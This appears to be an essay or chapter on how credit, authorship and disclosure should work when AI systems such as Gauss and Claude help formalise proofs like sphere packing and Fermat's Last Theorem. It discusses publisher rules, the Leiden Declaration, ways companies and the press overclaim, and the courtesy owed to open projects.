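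The sphere packing rewrite will make credit harder to assign. Gauss completed the first full proof, starting from the team's code, but later projects will probably import the team's new version, which may contain few of Gauss's lines. It would be misleading to say only that the team or Gauss "formalised" the theorem. Using Hariharan's terms, the team and Gauss could share credit for the verification, and the people now rewriting the proof could get separate credit for making it canonical.

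## Authorship, acknowledgement and overclaiming

The joint paper on sphere packing in eight dimensions has seven authors. Six led the human project, and the seventh, Auguste Poiroux, works for Math, Inc. Gauss wrote most of the code but is not an author. Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of authorship, which identifies who is responsible for mistakes, rewards the work, and helps people get jobs and grants.

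### What a name is for

An AI system can correct a mistake, as one of Claude's agents did on the last evening of the Fermat run, but it loses nothing by being wrong. A reader replying to *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in Columbia mathematician Michael Harris's newsletter Silicon Reckoner, argues that accountability means something only if it can affect whoever bears it. A company can bear some accountability, but its name doesn't tell readers which person to ask. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its ten August results, and it withdrew three flawed papers the day after releasing them in October.

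The people who run the system can take responsibility for a result if they understand it. The earlier human team can take responsibility for its own definitions and plan, but not for code it has never seen. With formalisation there is less to take responsibility for, because Lean checks the steps of the proof, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the statement, the definitions behind it and the announcement.

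Reward is harder to divide. The company gets its share in publicity and customers whether or not anyone lists it as an author. An operator's share depends on what they did. GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 after Liam Price prompted it, and experts then checked the solution. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, uses this example to ask who the author is. Vasily Ilin's 50 hours of supervision on the plasma proof give him a much stronger claim than a single prompt would.

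*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) separates three contributions: choosing the problems and building and running the scaffold; training the model; and explaining the solutions to other mathematicians. Its authors want the community to give more weight to choosing problems and explaining solutions. They chose the problems themselves, so they stand to gain credit, but the division is useful. It also suggests that the people now rewriting the sphere packing code are doing a formaliser's version of explaining.

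Leaving out the sphere packing team would have done more harm than leaving out Gauss, because only people have careers and most of the team were at an early stage of theirs. This is also a reason to name the company's staff, one of whom, Poiroux, was a PhD student.

### Who gets named

Sidharth Hariharan is listed first, and the other authors follow in alphabetical order. Hariharan and colleagues mention Gauss in the abstract and devote a section to its work. At the end they thank eleven contributors by name, including Heather Macbeth, who drafted the tactic for complex numbers, and Tito Sacchi, who led the volunteers working on the squared-sine formula. They therefore also had to decide which people to list as authors and which to thank, and some of those they thanked had done substantial work. Poiroux is a sensible co-author because he merged Gauss's code with the team's and answered the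 questions on Zulip, so he can answer for Gauss's part better than any other author.

Other projects credit human work differently. Anthropic credits the two human projects whose files Claude adapted for the Fermat proof, and Axiom lists 31 people by role. For the strong prime number theorem, Math, Inc. named the volunteers' project but not the volunteers. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes the human contribution in its conclusion, as several months of preparation that produced the blueprint and shaped the milestones.

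Credit also depends on how later papers cite a project. Aryal's citation for the sphere packing code lists Math, Inc., Hariharan, Viazovska and others as authors and adds that Gauss completed it. This is about as accurate as one line can be, and much better than the label "AI-written" that he uses elsewhere in his paper. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) instead cites the announcement by Math, Inc., with the company as the only author. That is correct, because the company wrote the announcement, but it gives the human team no credit. Projects could help by printing the citation they want others to use.

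Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that even careful citations cover only the work a mathematician uses directly, not the work it relied on. Credit for human results may therefore fade as more AI-generated proofs build on them, and Bachman thinks this may be unavoidable. Lean code could do better than ordinary papers, because a program can list every earlier theorem that a proof uses.

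### The rules

Publishers largely agree that an AI system cannot be an author. The London Mathematical Society does not let its journals list generative AI as an author because it cannot be accountable for the work. arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before refereeing, has the same rule. It also requires authors to report significant use of AI, and it holds each of them fully responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. Authors who post unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. According to CERN Courier (2026), the threshold for suspension is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations of papers that don't exist.

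The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science publisher, goes further, requiring authors to be identifiable people who made a substantial intellectual contribution and take full responsibility for everything in the work. It also doesn't currently allow collective authorship, so "OpenAI" couldn't be listed as an author any more than "Astra" could. Silicon Reckoner concludes that OpenAI would have to name people as authors to publish any of its August results in an ACM journal.

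The most widely endorsed text is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group of sixteen published in June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 3,300 people had signed it by the summer. The declaration, which is not binding, asks mathematicians to keep credit and responsibility with humans, include a section on the tools and computing they used, and actively seek out and credit the sources behind a result.

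All these rules suit papers better than code. Nobody has read the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, so nobody could vouch for each of them. A workable rule for formalisations would make named people responsible for the statement, its definitions and the checks.

A vague disclosure rule may achieve very little. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms that required authors to disclose their use of AI. He judged at least 12 of his 42 papers to be low-quality and heavily AI-written. Authors who broke the policy rarely faced discipline, and few of the well-meaning ones gave enough detail to be useful. One team admitted that they had never read their own paper and were testing whether it would get past human referees. This evidence comes from a single reviewer who had to guess which papers were AI-written, though the team's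 admission didn't depend on his guess.

### Saying what the machine did

Several proposals from 2026 would make disclosures more specific. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, wants authors to publish the exact model version, the prompts and the harness. When OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about graphs, it released the whole two-page prompt, which told some agents to try different approaches independently and others to look for flaws in their work. But it did not say which version of the model it had used. Boldt worries that prompting will become a secret art, as solving the cubic equation was in the sixteenth century. The same prompt can give different answers each time, but other people can run it several times and compare the results.

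Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, prefers to disclose AI use by function, such as literature search, proof repair or formalisation, and would normally omit the product's name to avoid advertising it. Readers need Guo's list to see who did what and Boldt's to repeat the work.

*From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) proposes a scale from L0, where no generative system was used, to L4, where the authors must list the generated sections, the formal dependencies, an audit record, a responsible human and who had the authority to stop the work. A single scale suits formalisation badly. In the Fermat project, the machine wrote nearly all the code but had no part in discovering the proof, and the checking was unusually strong. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) handles this better by describing each stage of research separately, from posing the problem to explaining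 the result. Separate descriptions help because a highly autonomous search for a proof can still be followed by strong checking, and a text written by people may contain unchecked steps.

For sphere packing in eight dimensions, a few sentences would be enough:

People wrote the formal statement, its definitions, the blueprint and about 20,000 lines of code, some of it with AI. Gauss started from these and took five days to prove everything that was missing. Math, Inc. reports that nobody gave Gauss mathematical hints during the run. The human team confirmed that Gauss had not changed their definitions. Math, Inc. has not published the prompts, the computing used or any failed attempts.

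Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician affiliated with Lille University, would also have authors disclose their own circumstances. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), she says that she holds a temporary position and has no professional AI account. Such disclosures would make comparisons fairer, since a volunteer with a free evening has far fewer resources than a company with dozens of agents.

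*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) explains that software can record who requested what and which agent did it, but the community still has to decide what counts as a contribution. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes deciding this in public, on a site where mathematicians would discuss, correct, attribute and eventually validate AI-generated results.

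Authors also need a reason to be honest about their use of AI. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs about Banach spaces, argues that researchers should not have to choose between an effective method and proper recognition, and that a theorem's value should not depend on how someone found it. Guo takes nearly the opposite view. When judging a paper, he would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand.

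Guo's rule cleverly ensures that authors would gain nothing by hiding their use of AI. But it shares a flaw with the Shapley value, which is that credit for past work would shrink as the tools improved. A better way to encourage honesty is to stop treating disclosure of AI use as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Does a proof need a human author?

Harris, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, argues in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that who counts as an author is a political decision that logic cannot settle. Physicists have already had to make such decisions. One collaboration at Stanford made every physicist member an author and added the engineers for its first paper. Another, at Fermilab, at one point required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. Harris would give authorship only to something that intends to be an author. If a falling pile of blocks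 happened to spell out a proof, he writes, the blocks would not be its author. During the decades of court cases over the gas leak at Bhopal, nobody suggested holding the tank responsible.

The best reply comes from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who has not signed the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he discusses the counterexample that an OpenAI model found to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model used deep mathematics that people had created, and people explained the counterexample very well. But nobody has credited a human with the solution, and Gowers thinks nobody should. If authors must be human, such a result has either no author or one who did not find it. OpenAI made a similar argument in August, writing that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about.

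Harris takes Gowers to be saying that AI should be eligible for authorship, but Gowers's own text is more tentative. He expects the ownership of theorems to matter less, and notes that people manage perfectly well without naming stars after astronomers. If one person gets a model to solve a famous problem and another works out how to explain the solution, he thinks the second person should get most of the credit.

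Much of this disagreement would go away if papers separated authorship from discovery. The authors would be the people who answer for the text, and a sentence under their names could identify the system that found the proof. Harris is right that this would be a choice, and it would be a good one. It would also suit formalisations, where Gowers's difficulty is smaller because the theorem normally has a human author and only the code lacks one.

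Benjamin Friedman's objection on Proofs and Prompts goes beyond OpenAI's choice of author name. He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority. Following the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, he describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who refuses to believe anything until forced to. Lean automates the sceptic, so someone who sees only the certificate has not done any of the doubting by which mathematicians correct and sharpen their intuitions.

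Boldt argues that a formal proof is much more likely to be right than a long, novel informal argument, and easier to check. Mathematicians also rely on authority all the time. For example, few who cite the classification of finite simple groups have read its 15,000 pages. Lean is a better authority than most, because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check.

Friedman's point about understanding still holds despite this reply, and it is a strong reason to name people, because a sceptic needs someone to question. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result if they could not give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. For a formalisation of a known theorem, the talk would have to cover the statement, the definitions and how the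 code proves the theorem, which is more than most announcements offer.

### Four ways to overclaim

Overclaiming means making a result look bigger, or more the work of a machine, than the evidence supports. This can happen even when every sentence is true.

The most common way to overclaim is to count time only from when the AI started work. Math, Inc. mentioned 200,000 lines of sphere packing code alongside a "three-week effort", although people had written some of those lines over the previous two years. The company itself made this error. It knew when the project had begun and could have corrected the comparison in half a sentence.

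Another form of overclaiming is to call work autonomous when it followed somebody else's plan. The Hacker News reader who thought Gauss had formalised sphere packing "entirely autonomously" was commenting on a page that credited people with the blueprint. The mistake was mostly the reader's fault, but the company made it easier by writing on the same page that Gauss had used only the original paper for the 24-dimensional case.

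The word "prove" can also make a formalisation sound like a discovery. The Next Web ran the headline "The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it". The man is Kevin Buzzard, whose grant is for formalising a proof. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic had written "formalizing" in its own title, so the press introduced the error. Lean users say they have "proved" a theorem when the code compiles, but general readers can't be expected to know that.

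Code can seem to cover a theorem that it does not state. The code accompanying OpenAI's paper 194, on Lech's conjecture, proves only a corollary. If a reader assumes that it covers the conjecture, the error is mainly OpenAI's, since a one-line label would have prevented it.

The *Leiden Declaration* warns that announcements by press release tend to overstate the machine's part and undervalue earlier human work. Gowers worries less about this because plenty of people publicly point out the hype. He is right about specialists, who were questioning Math, Inc. on Zulip within two hours of its first big announcement, but few people who see only a headline will read the correction.

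### Underclaiming

Companies' own texts are often more careful about credit and claims than other people's accounts of them. Math, Inc. named all six leaders of the sphere packing team, and Anthropic reported its failed attempts.

People can also overstate the importance of human preparation. Gauss proved the contour identities that had held up experts for months, and Axiom's agents found a gap in a paper from 1986. EPFL's statement that Gauss had helped with "certain intermediate steps" was about as misleading as a headline that credits only AI.

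Hariharan and colleagues conclude from Gauss's use of their code that robust definitions and detailed proof strategies matter in any formalisation. I agree, but people may not have to supply them. By September, Claude's agents had written most of the missing definitions for a far longer proof, so within months the sphere packing paper was out of date as a guide to what AI still needs.

### Entering an open project

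An outsider can describe a result accurately and still have behaved badly in getting it. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should keep competition separate from attribution and from the handling of ideas shared in confidence. He writes that scooping is unfortunately not new, and that it is more common than the community likes to think.

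He also thinks that mathematics exists to advance public knowledge, not to give researchers a rewarding experience. Cancer researchers who rejected a quick cure because they valued running the experiments would get no sympathy. On this view, enjoying a problem doesn't give volunteers the right to keep it to themselves.

In *Care for a little more AI?*, Duminil-Copin (2026) accepts that AI will help with problems that have urgent applications, but replies that what suits some areas of mathematics may not suit others. Sphere packing is a good example, since the public had no urgent need for the formal proof. Juhász's argument is much stronger for the classification, where the formal proof exposed a real gap.

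A company should be free to compete with an open project, but it still owes the project some courtesy. The Leiden Declaration asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a living statement of ethics that could include a code of conduct and guidance on licensing formal libraries. An open licence settles whether a company may copy the code, but not whether it should write to the maintainers first.

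A company should tell the project's maintainers before the run starts. A private message would address most of the concerns it may have about publicising a run that then fails or alerting a rival. Giving notice helps the company too, and might have spared Poiroux some of the work of reconciling Gauss's code with the team's later changes.

The duty is weaker when the outsider isn't completing the project's own code. Anthropic told Buzzard about the Fermat proof only after the run had ended, which did little harm because the two projects had different aims.

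Students need more protection than other contributors. The sphere packing team protected Hariharan's master's thesis by keeping its repository private at first, which shut everyone else out. A public list of tasks reserved for theses, each with an end date, would be less restrictive. Companies could still test their systems on those tasks and hold back the proofs until the student had finished. The arrangement relies on goodwill, and anyone with an AI subscription can now break it, perhaps without knowing it exists. Supervisors would be wise to set theses that a student can pass by explaining the mathematics, even if a finished proof appears halfway through.

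Partial results are worth sharing early. Math, Inc. submitted only some of the 30 proofs that Gauss had found by autumn 2025. The maintainers may not have had time to review them all, but a public branch with the unreviewed proofs and a list of the lemmas they covered would have taken almost none of their time and let volunteers move on to something else.
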